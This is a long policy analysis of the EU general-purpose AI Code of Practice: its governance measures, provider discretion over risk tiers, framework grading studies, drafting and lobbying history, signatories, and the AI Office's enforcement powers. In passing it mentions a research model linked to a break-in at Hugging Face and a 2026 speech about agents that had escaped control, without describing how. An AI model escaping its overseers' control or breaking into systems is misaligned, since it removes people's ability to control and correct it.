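Measure 8.1 requires a company to define four responsibilities and allocate them across its organisation. It also describes an arrangement that, if it suits the risks from the company's models, the Chapter presumes to be sufficient:

| Responsibility | Arrangement presumed sufficient | Simpler version for small and medium-sized firms |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body | Mainly one member of the supervisory board |
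| Ownership: managing the risks | Executives who also run the business that creates them, such as the head of research | None |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who is not also responsible for that business | At least one executive with this task |
| Assurance: checking that the process is adequate | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with an audit function or equivalent | Periodic assessment by the supervisory board |

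A company may organise itself differently, but it then loses the presumption and has to show that its own allocation is clear and suitable. Measure 4.1 has no similar presumption, so no tier, however low, guarantees that a provider's acceptance criteria are good enough.

The other two measures leave providers more room. Under Measure 8.2, the board must oversee the allocation of appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, and its examples include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Protection from retaliation is also only an example, although it could matter a great deal to employees in the United States. According to Prović, the EU's whistleblower directive probably wouldn't protect them.

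Even the exact wording of Measure 8.1 needs interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should prioritise. It focuses on Measure 8.1, for which it provides a detailed checklist, because this measure needs more clarification than the other two. It also relates all three measures to best practices in other safety-critical industries.

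The report uses the usual methods of legal interpretation, which are based on the ordinary meaning of the words (literal), the surrounding text and related law (systematic), and the purpose of the rule (teleological). It also considers two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*. *Effet utile* favours a reading that gives a rule practical effect.

These methods can be applied to a large company whose head of research also supervises its risk assessments. On a literal reading, the arrangement falls outside the presumption, because the executive who supports and monitors the process must not also be responsible for research. A systematic reading supports the same conclusion, since Measure 8.3 mentions sufficient independence for staff who assess risk. The rule's purpose supports it too, which is presumably to ensure that someone senior can object to a launch without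 objecting to their own work.

Proportionality might excuse a firm of thirty people from the requirement of separation, which the simplified version doesn't repeat. *Effet utile* is the principle that a rule should be read so that it has practical effect. It matters if a large company appoints a chief risk officer who never sees the test results, because the company would then have filled the post only on paper.

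### Limits on the provider's discretion

Where the Chapter leaves a decision to the provider, it usually requires reasons. Under Measure 4.1, a provider must justify how its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Its records under Measure 10.1 must also cover its key decisions, so they might show if it chose its tiers first and looked for reasons later.

Recital (i) limits how a provider may read the text. In it, signatories recognise that purposive interpretation, which reads each measure in light of the Chapter's aim, is particularly important because AI develops so fast. For example, a provider could call a single cyber scenario about a lone amateur "appropriate" if it ignored the scenario's purpose, but it would struggle to defend that scenario as a way of finding out what organised criminals could do.

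Under the same recital, the Chapter must be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act, so the AI Office can narrow a provider's discretion without amending the Code. The Commission's report on Commitment 8 may not have this effect, because it offers recommendations and a checklist, and it is about the Code rather than the Act.

Recital (f) also allows a provider to use alternative methods, rather than copy its competitors, if it can demonstrate that they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

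The AI Office can demand information and impose fines, but it often reviews these decisions only after the provider has released the model.

### What companies commit to when left to themselves

Companies wrote their own safety frameworks before the Code existed, and these give some idea of how they use this freedom. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, giving quotations and reasons for each score. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

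Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score with every best provision |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Mitigation | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
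| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap in governance suggests that good practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them. Banking and aviation have long used boards, risk officers and auditors. For risk analysis, even the best provisions combined reach only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods. This may help explain why the drafters could be exact in Measure 8.1 but left Measure 4.1 so open.

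The companies were also clearer about who decides than about how much risk they would accept. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead or stop. All twelve scored below 25 per cent for defining the risk they would tolerate, and none expressed it as a combination of severity and probability. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

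Measure 8.1 favours separating roles, but the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail. The officer's duties included approving the training and release of models, so it was unclear whether the officer was meant to make those decisions or challenge them. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit.

Providers can also weaken their commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber evaluations. Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerating AI research used to give doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example, but now refers only to "historical rates". Neither company clearly justified its changes. Measure 1.3 requires signatories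 to attach a changelog to each new version of their Framework, explaining how and why it changed. That should make such revisions much easier for the AI Office to question, though the public may never see the explanation.

The study's benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and its grades reflect whether a public document contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good or whether the company keeps it. A company could score well with a precise threshold set far too high. SaferAI, which carried out the study, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study assessed Anthropic's scaling policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced.

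Other graders rank the companies differently. In this study, Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also ranked Google DeepMind above Meta. So the studies are better evidence of gaps that nearly all companies share than of which company is safest.

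### The case for letting providers decide

Providers know their models best, which is one reason to leave these decisions to them. They have the training records, the unreleased versions and staff who have used the model for months, while the AI Office may first see the full results on the day of release. This is a strong reason to let providers design the tests but a weaker one to let them choose the level of acceptable harm, because a provider can know how well its model hacks without knowing how much hacking the public should tolerate.

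Defenders of discretion can also point to the immature science, but this is an argument against fixed test scores, not against every fixed limit. If the Code had fixed a score on a particular test in 2025, models might have reached the maximum within a year, or the test might have turned out to be flawed. Providers that can change their criteria can correct such mistakes. A limit expressed in deaths or euros of damage, however, would not become obsolete when a test did. Poor data are also a reason for more caution under the precautionary principle in recital (g), and letting providers choose their own criteria doesn't guarantee that they will be more cautious.

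The duties must also be proportionate to the risks, as Article 56 requires. A model with weak cyber capabilities and strong filters doesn't need the same scrutiny as a powerful one that anyone can download, and a uniform rule could easily be too strict for the first and too lax for the second. Proportionality justifies treating different risks differently, but it doesn't explain why two equally dangerous models should face different limits.

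### The case against

Letting providers decide for themselves creates a conflict of interest, because a provider earns the revenue from a release while hospitals and other outsiders bear much of the harm. Providers can answer that a disaster would drive away customers, bring lawsuits and damage their reputation, and that Measure 8.1 encourages them to separate the people who assess risk from those who sell the model. These pressures do restrain providers, but a company may never pay for harm that nobody can trace to its model. Judging by the 2025 scores, few companies had documented much internal separation.

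Competition can make the problem worse, even among companies that mean well. If a cautious provider restricts a model and a rival sells a similar one to everyone, the cautious provider loses customers and has a reason to change its risk tier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has noted that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies when competitors use weaker safeguards. This is a good argument against a threshold that binds only one company, but it is much weaker if the threshold binds all of them.

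Competition can also raise standards under the Code, since a better evaluation method developed by one provider can become the state of the art for everyone. This works poorly for risk tiers, because a stricter tier is not a new technique that rivals must adopt.

Critics can also object that the providers' thresholds can't be compared. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, xAI referred to more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, OpenAI to thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Google DeepMind to "severe harm" without a definition. The best reply is that the AI Office can make comparisons the public can't, because it sees every signatory's full Framework. But full access doesn't help much if one company counts the number of networks broken into and another promises to avoid "meaningful uplift".

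### Two providers with the same result

Suppose two providers test their models on the same 200 simulated networks, and each model breaks into 44 per cent of them.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 44% | 44% |
| Safety margin | 5 points | 10 points |
| Score to compare with the tiers | 49% | 54% |
| Start of the tier that requires vetted access | 45% | 60% |
| Decision | Vetted users only | Sale to everyone |

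Provider B makes the less cautious decision despite its larger safety margin, so a regulator that looked only at margins would wrongly conclude that B is more cautious. Both sets of tiers can satisfy the formal conditions in Measure 4.1. The reasons for the difference determine whether it is defensible.

Perhaps B has much better filters and can suspend accounts within minutes, while A's filters are easy to evade. Their products would then carry different risks, and proportionality would support different decisions. Providers' knowledge of their own safeguards is also a good reason to let them make the first judgement.

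Two providers may also have the same safeguards but different risk estimates. Suppose A's experts expect the model to add €200 million of damage a year, B's expect €40 million, and both companies would accept up to €100 million. Both providers could be acting in good faith, because the difference comes from immature science, and experts disagreed about as widely in the cyber study by Murray and colleagues. The AI Office should ask both for their assumptions, and it would have grounds to question B's margin if B had ignored the higher estimates.

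Discretion is hardest to defend when both providers have the same safeguards and the same estimates. Both expect €120 million of extra damage a year, but A would accept up to €50 million and B up to €200 million. None of the arguments for discretion explains this difference, because the providers know the same things about their models, rely on the same science and face the same risk. They disagree only about how much harm other people should bear, and B profits from its higher limit. If A then loses its customers to B, it has a commercial reason to raise its own limit the following year.

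The AI Office could tell B that its justification is inadequate, but the Chapter contains no figure for the Office to cite. The Office might not even notice that A and B disagree, because real providers rarely use the same test or state their limits in euros. If providers were asked, through guidance, to express their limits in expected deaths and damage per year, each could still choose its own tests and tiers, and the Office could see that B accepts four times as much harm as A.

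## How the Code was drafted and who lobbied to change it

The second draft of the Code required companies to define their risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", which would have made it easier to notice when one provider accepts four times as much harm as another. The drafters removed that requirement in March 2025, explaining that it contradicted another part of the same measure, which let companies define tiers in different ways.

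Many other provisions changed between November 2024 and July 2025, while companies, governments and campaign groups lobbied the drafters for conflicting changes. The evidence that lobbying caused the changes is good for some provisions and much weaker for others.

### Thirteen experts and four working groups

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with legal advice and organisational support from the AI Office. According to the Code's second draft, the Office selected them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests at stake, and for a balance of gender and geography. They divided into four working groups, one of which covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance, and their work became the Safety and Security Chapter. The AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former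 member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired these three groups.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest in taking part and that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Most accounts put the number of participants at about 1,000. The approved organisations could attend meetings and comment in writing on each draft. Companies that develop general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs, and the drafters met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

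| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Opening consultation closes with 427 submissions |
| November 2024 | First draft, which drew 354 responses |
| December 2024 | Second draft, which drew 336 responses |
| March 2025 | Third draft, with comments due by 30 March |
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline in the AI Act, which the drafters missed |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) gives the numbers of responses. The drafting was fast for a text of this importance. Participants had to comment on the second draft by 15 January, which put much of the comment period over Christmas. The drafters were also short of time, and warned in December that if a passage hadn't changed, they might not have got to it yet.

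### What changed between the drafts

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments on systemic risk | 19 | 16 | 10 |
| Performance indicators | Yes | No | No |
| External evaluation before release | Required, with exceptions | Required from November 2025, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions |
| Six-monthly Model Report updates | Yes, as some stakeholders read it | No | Yes, for the most capable models |
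| Publication | Redacted Framework and Model Reports | Redacted Framework, and Model Reports or summaries, where necessary | Summaries, where necessary |
| Protection of whistleblowers | Separate commitment | Separate, shorter commitment | An example of a healthy risk culture |

The number of commitments fell from 19 to 10, but the drafters merged many of them rather than cutting them. For instance, the third draft combined the second draft's separate commitments on evaluating risk and on deciding whether to develop and deploy a model.

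Dropping the performance indicators was a bigger change. In December, the drafters said they expected the final Code to have more detailed indicators than the second draft. Three months later, they removed all the indicators and told participants not to expect any in the final version. Their main reason was that companies could game them. One indicator counted the engineering hours a company spent on bringing out a model's abilities, which staff could have run up by spending hundreds of hours on easy prompts. The drafters also considered this measure a poor fit for companies of different sizes. The decision was reasonable, but it left the AI Office with fewer fixed measures for judging whether a company had done enough.

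### External evaluation

The main disputes over external evaluation were about exceptions and practical conditions. After the second draft, stakeholders objected that there were too few competent evaluators, that some might not protect trade secrets, and that the draft named the AI Office as a possible evaluator. In response, the drafters postponed the requirement to 2 November 2025, let companies refuse any evaluator who wouldn't protect confidential information, and clarified that companies could choose their own evaluators.

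The drafters also explained more fully when a company could skip external evaluation because its model was similar to a safe one. Their first version required that the new model have no additional modalities, capabilities or affordances, so a model that had gained only the ability to generate images would have needed external evaluation for every risk, including nuclear weapons. Under the final Chapter, a new ability matters only for the risks that it could materially increase.

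That is more sensible, but it gives companies more room for judgement. When Oliver and colleagues introduced a related exemption for models derived from a safe one, they warned that too broad a definition could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback.

The final text also suggests a longer public call to find an evaluator, 20 business days rather than the third draft's minimum of two weeks.

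### What the AI Office learns, and when

The third draft would have given the AI Office information about each model earlier, by requiring companies to send an "adequacy assessment" within four weeks of notifying the Office about a model. The assessment would have included the risks the company had identified, its forecasts, any test results so far and its plans for further tests.

In the earlier calendar, the company notifies the Commission by 25 January 2027 and releases its model on 7 September. Under the third draft, the AI Office would have received this assessment by 22 February. Under the final Chapter, the Office receives the company's general Framework at about that time and may not see any test results for the model until September.

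The third draft also required updates during training if significant risks arose before release, for example because AI was making the company's researchers five times as productive. Companies also had to "consider notifying" the AI Office if they made significant internal use of a very capable model that they didn't intend to sell in the EU. The final Chapter has no separate commitment on notifications and no early assessment of individual models. The duty to consider notifying was weak, but it might have covered research models like the one behind the break-in at Hugging Face. Lawyers now dispute that model's status under the Act.

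Other reporting rules became stricter. The third draft required companies to keep their documentation for 12 months after they retired a model, or three years in total for a model that was on sale for two years. The final Chapter requires them to keep it for at least ten years from the model's release.

### Publication and smaller firms

The second draft required companies to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports, with redactions. Oliver and colleagues noted that publication was already common practice in the industry, but in the third draft they required it only where "necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". They made this change "to better align with the AI Act". The final Chapter keeps the condition and requires companies to publish only summaries.

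The drafters also added relief for small and medium-sized firms. Under the third draft, only larger companies had to explain in their Model Reports why their tests were state of the art and how valid they were. Small firms that lacked the money or staff to meet the scientific standards for testing could agree on an alternative with the AI Office. The final Chapter simplifies this by letting smaller firms submit shorter Model Reports and get help from the AI Office in arranging external evaluations.

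This relief probably matters to very few companies, because few firms small enough to qualify can pay for a training run of 10^25 operations. The third draft defined a small or medium-sized firm as one with fewer than 250 employees and either less than €50 million in turnover or less than €43 million in total assets. A firm that belongs to a larger group may have to include the group's figures.

### The case against a demanding Code

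Large providers argued mainly that the drafters were exceeding their powers. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a serious threat to AI innovation in the EU. Google and Microsoft told member states that the requirements went beyond the scope of the Act. This is a serious argument, because Parliament and the member states agreed on four duties for these companies, and thirteen appointed experts shouldn't be able to add a fifth. It works well against mandatory publication, which Article 55(1) doesn't mention, but less well against detailed rules on testing, because Article 55(1) requires companies to evaluate their models and Article 56 leaves the method to codes of practice.

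Meta made the same complaint about the final text. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in UGGC Avocats, 2025). By then, the drafters had removed the performance indicators, made publication conditional and given companies more freedom to choose their methods. Meta may have thought the remaining requirements were still excessive, but its position suggests that further small concessions would not have satisfied it.

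Many European businesses had a different interest because they use frontier models but don't develop them. In July 2025, more than 40 large companies signed a letter urging the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act's implementation. Kaplan said Meta shared their fear that overreach would delay frontier models in Europe and hold back the companies that build on them. But Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, had argued earlier that year that a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI were bigger problems than regulation.

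The US government objected to the Code and to EU digital rules in general. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission confirmed receiving a letter against the Code from the US Mission to the EU. The letter called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the Act, according to Bloomberg, as cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. The letter mattered more than an ordinary submission because President Trump had threatened tariffs in February against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies.

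### The case for a stronger Code

Civil society groups wanted the Code to protect people who had no part in developing or buying the models. They protested most strongly when the third draft made it optional to assess most risks to fundamental rights. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, objected that companies would decide for themselves which of those risks were foreseeable. Reporters Without Borders, which had warned about deepfakes, propaganda and inaccurate information from language models, left the process. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker without them.

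Corporate Europe Observatory reports that eight current and former members of the European Parliament who had passed the law also expressed "great concern" about the optional risks in a letter to Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen.

A later case shows how little a member can do once the Code is finished. One member complained that the Code seemed to exempt companies, in some circumstances, from the Act's duty to keep information on energy consumption up to date, and wanted the Commission to amend the Code to match the Act. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The resulting inquiry began on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026).

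Researchers who work on AI safety and governance worried that the Commission cared too much about getting companies to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that this let companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. Oueslati works on AI governance at The Future Society, a non-profit, and Nemitz is a former Commission director. They point out that companies often call a rule unworkable and then comply with it. Google, for example, said it couldn't handle requests under the right to be forgotten, and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. They also think a strong Code would help the industry, because a clear standard of care would make AI risks easier to insure.

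They seem right about the companies' leverage, but they underestimate it in one respect. They say the Commission would have to propose alternative rules if the large companies stayed away, but Article 56 allowed such rules but didn't require them. The Commission also had good reason to avoid drafting its own rules weeks before the duties took effect.

### The complaint about privileged access

On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation based on insider interviews and leaked lobby papers. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting and used them to weaken the Code.

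The investigators' main evidence concerns the provider workshops, where roughly thirty companies, fifteen of them from the United States, had direct discussions with the chairs. The other 350 or so organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. In the meetings they couldn't unmute themselves or use a chat, so they responded to speakers with emojis. Sources told the investigators that participants never received minutes of the provider workshops, despite a promise to share them. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. According to van der Geest, the organisers said at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

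Some participants confirmed parts of this account. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council said she had asked for a list of participants and never received one, so she wrote down names from the screen to find possible allies. Her organisation called the procedures flawed and favourable to the AI industry in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

The Commission rejected the conclusion. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the drafts, which list the provider workshops as part of the process.

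A better defence of treating companies differently is that the Code tells them how to test their models, and only they know whether a given test is practical before a launch. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act didn't require the AI Office to include civil society at all. These reasons justify the workshops, but they don't explain why other participants never saw the minutes.

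Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. They did outnumber developers by more than ten to one, but a company that can explain its objections to the drafters in a small meeting has more influence than one of 350 organisations competing for ten questions.

The investigators also criticised the Commission for hiring the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the process. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model developers, and CEPS had large technology companies among its paying members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman in June.

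These ties are a reason for concern, but they don't show that anyone distorted the Code. The consultants mostly organised meetings and communications. According to insiders, they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. One draft drew more than 300 responses, so a biased summary could have influenced the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties "could compromise" the consultants' interests but did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

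### What lobbying demonstrably changed

The strongest public evidence that lobbying caused a change is a statement by the drafters that they changed the text in response to a request, since a company can want a change and later get it for other reasons. The third draft has many such statements, because the drafters added a summary of changes after most commitments.

| Change in the third draft | Who had asked for it | Reason the drafters gave |
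|---|---|---|
| No separate check on whether a company followed its Framework | Many stakeholders, "in particular providers" | Too much paperwork for the benefit |
| Companies may refuse evaluators who won't protect trade secrets | "Some stakeholders", presumably companies | Concern about confidential information |
| Publication only where necessary | Industry groups that opposed going beyond the Act | Better fit with the Act |
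| Discrimination no longer a mandatory risk | Google and Microsoft, in identical wording | The legal definition of systemic risk, and other laws |
| No performance indicators | Not stated | Companies could game them |
| Incident records kept for 36 months, up from 12 | Multiple stakeholders | 12 months was too short |

The clearest example of industry influence is the removal of the separate check on whether providers followed their Frameworks. Providers objected to the check, and the drafters removed it, citing that objection. Providers made their argument through a consultation open to every participant, so their influence was not necessarily privileged. They also succeeded only in part, because the final Chapter requires them to record each failure to follow the Framework in their yearly review.

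Corporate Europe Observatory shows that Google and Microsoft asked for the change on discrimination in the same words and that the drafters then made it. The identical wording suggests that the companies coordinated or copied from a common source. It doesn't show that lobbying caused the change, because the legal definition gave the drafters a separate reason to make it. Both explanations may be partly true, since lobbyists can persuade drafters with a good legal argument.

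Lobbying probably also contributed to the change on publication. The drafters' reason for it was almost the same as the industry's argument against going beyond the Act, but the drafters did not attribute the change to lobbying in the draft.

The companies' clearest gains may have been on copyright. According to the investigation, "copyright due diligence" on other parties' datasets became "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" after Google and Microsoft attacked the earlier wording. A non-profit representative who followed the negotiations said the industry also resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The Safety and Security Chapter may therefore have attracted less pressure than the public dispute over the Code suggests.

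Some of the lobbying failed. External evaluation stayed mandatory, with exceptions, although the industry had asked to make it optional. The Commission also refused at that stage to delay the Act, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

The last round of drafting is the hardest to judge because the drafters were working behind closed doors and the final Chapter, unlike the third draft, has no summaries of changes. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote on 30 June 2025 that leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. If so, these companies had their greatest advantage when the public could see the least of the process.

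But only some of the results of that round favour the companies. The drafters dropped the early assessments of individual models and reduced protection for whistleblowers to an example. However, they brought back the six-monthly updates, although providers had strongly preferred updates triggered by material changes. They also required companies to keep their records for much longer. The drafters may have traded some requirements for others, or changed their minds.

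### Did the Code demand too much?

The mapping study by Stelling and colleagues is the best available test of the complaint that the Code required too much. They compared companies' public documents with the third draft and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety and security measures.

Several companies had already written publicly about most of these subjects, though no law required them to. This undermines one version of the complaint, that the drafters invented burdens unknown to the industry. A company that calls such a measure unworkable would have to explain why its competitors had adopted something similar.

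The researchers say their study doesn't measure legal compliance and takes no position on the Code or on companies' policies. Companies had mentioned most of the right subjects, but their frameworks later received low grades, which suggests that many would still have had to do a lot more work.

Five companies are also a minority of the more than a dozen in the study, so a measure could count as having precedents even if most companies had published nothing about it. The Code could be a real burden for those companies, especially if they were smaller or had only recently started to build frontier models.

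A company can also object to a binding rule that matches what it already does. If it tests its models for four weeks by choice, it can shorten the tests when a competitor is about to launch. Once it has signed a code, it has to justify that decision to a regulator. This loss of flexibility is a real disadvantage for the company, but it is also much of the reason for having a code, since companies have weakened voluntary commitments without clearly explaining why.

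The study can't settle the legal complaint, because a practice can be common in the industry without the Act requiring it. The drafters accepted this distinction when they stopped requiring publication in every case, even though they believed most of the industry already published such documents. The companies' strongest objection was therefore about the limits of the Act, and it succeeded on a requirement they could have met relatively easily.

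## Who signed, what signing does in law, and how the duties are enforced

Providers can choose whether to sign the Code. Signing mainly changes how a company shows that it complies with the four duties in Article 55(1), and how closely the AI Office checks. A company that refuses to sign still has these duties, and the Commission can still find that a signatory has breached them.

### Reliance, presumption and proof

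Article 55(2) of the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Only complying with the standard creates a presumption of conformity with the Act; signing the Code does not, although this is commonly claimed. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. None yet covers the systemic-risk duties.

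| What the company can show | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| It follows the Code | It has evidence of compliance, which the Commission weighs |
| It follows a harmonised standard | The Commission must presume compliance with the duties that the standard covers, unless it can show otherwise |
| Conclusive proof of compliance | Neither a code nor a standard provides this |

Suppose a provider tests its model as the Chapter describes but misses a serious hacking ability. If a harmonised standard had prescribed those tests, the AI Office would have to overcome the presumption before it could find a breach. Under the Code, the provider can point to the measures it followed, but the AI Office can weigh that evidence against the missed ability from the start.

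The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Adherence could hardly be conclusive, because many measures require something "appropriate", and a company and the AI Office may disagree about whether the company followed them. Measure 8.1 may confuse readers because it presumes that a certain division of responsibilities is sufficient. That presumption concerns compliance with the Code's own measure, unlike the Act's presumption, which concerns compliance with the law.

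Article 56 of the Act provides for an assessment of whether a code covers the Act's duties, and the Commission and the AI Board concluded that this Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. They assessed the text, not any company's conduct. Still, the Commission would probably find it awkward to fine a company that had faithfully followed a code it endorsed. That reluctance may be worth nearly as much to a careful signatory as a formal presumption of compliance.

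### Who signed

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission's list named 21 signatories of the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The others are Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, Bria AI, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. Many of them probably have no model above the compute threshold, in which case the Chapter's commitments do not currently apply to them.

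xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. The Commission accepts this, but xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. With xAI's signature, the developers of all four models that CSET counted above the threshold in 2025 have signed the Chapter.

Meta is the main company that refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan announced the refusal in July 2025, writing that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

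His complaint about legal uncertainty is a weak argument for not signing. A signatory may well be unsure whether its safety margin is "appropriate", but a non-signatory has to work out what the Act's much shorter text requires without an agreed method. His complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act is a better argument, because a company that believes some measures have no basis in the Act has a sensible reason not to promise to follow them.

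Meta refused to sign the Code but is still part of the discussion about enforcement. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen named Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind when she spoke to the scientific panel in October 2026 about agents that had escaped control.

No large Chinese developer is on the list either. Some may not owe the systemic-risk duties, because their models were trained with less compute than the threshold and the Commission hasn't designated them. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that the exemptions for open models don't cover models with systemic risk, so an open licence doesn't exempt the other developers from these duties. It also reports that the Commission sent some of its first requests for information to unnamed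 Chinese companies.

The duties could be hard to enforce against such a company. If it has no European office and gives its model away, it may have few assets in the EU from which the Commission could collect a fine, and a recall would not reach copies people had already downloaded.

### What a company outside the Code must show

Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its measures with those in the Code and explains the differences.

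A non-signatory's method can be quite unlike the Code's. It might estimate the yearly deaths and damage its model would add and set a fixed limit on each, instead of using capability tiers. The AI Office could find this adequate, and might even prefer it, since such limits are easier to compare than tiers. But the company would have to defend the whole method, including parts that a signatory could justify by citing the Chapter.

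Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reports that under the guidelines signatories can expect increased trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will need to provide more detail. Critics could say that this makes a voluntary code compulsory in practice. The criticism has some force, since a gap analysis measures even companies that rejected the Code against it. But the extra requests may also have an innocent explanation, because the AI Office already has a signatory's Framework and Model Reports and has to ask a non-signatory for the equivalent.

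### Requests, evaluations and orders

Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission three powers over providers, which it exercises through the AI Office.

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

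Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has received isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to add safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, and it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by changing its behaviour, without a formal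 finding against it.

In the earlier hacking example, the AI Office might ask the provider for its test records and learn that the provider's staff had tested the model for only four days. The Office could then bring in its own experts. If they found that the model broke into 60 per cent of the networks, not the reported 42, the provider might offer to sell only to vetted security firms, and the Commission could make that offer binding. A binding offer like this is also called a commitment, but it is legally much stronger than a commitment in the Code.

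### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently infringing the Act. The 3 per cent limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion.

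Sources disagree about the maximum fine for refusing a request for information. Christoph gives 1 per cent or €7.5 million, while Mondaq gives 3 per cent or €15 million. Mondaq appears to be right, because Article 101 sets the same maximum for ignored requests and refused access as for other infringements. The lower figures are in Article 99(5), which covers companies giving misleading information to national authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems.

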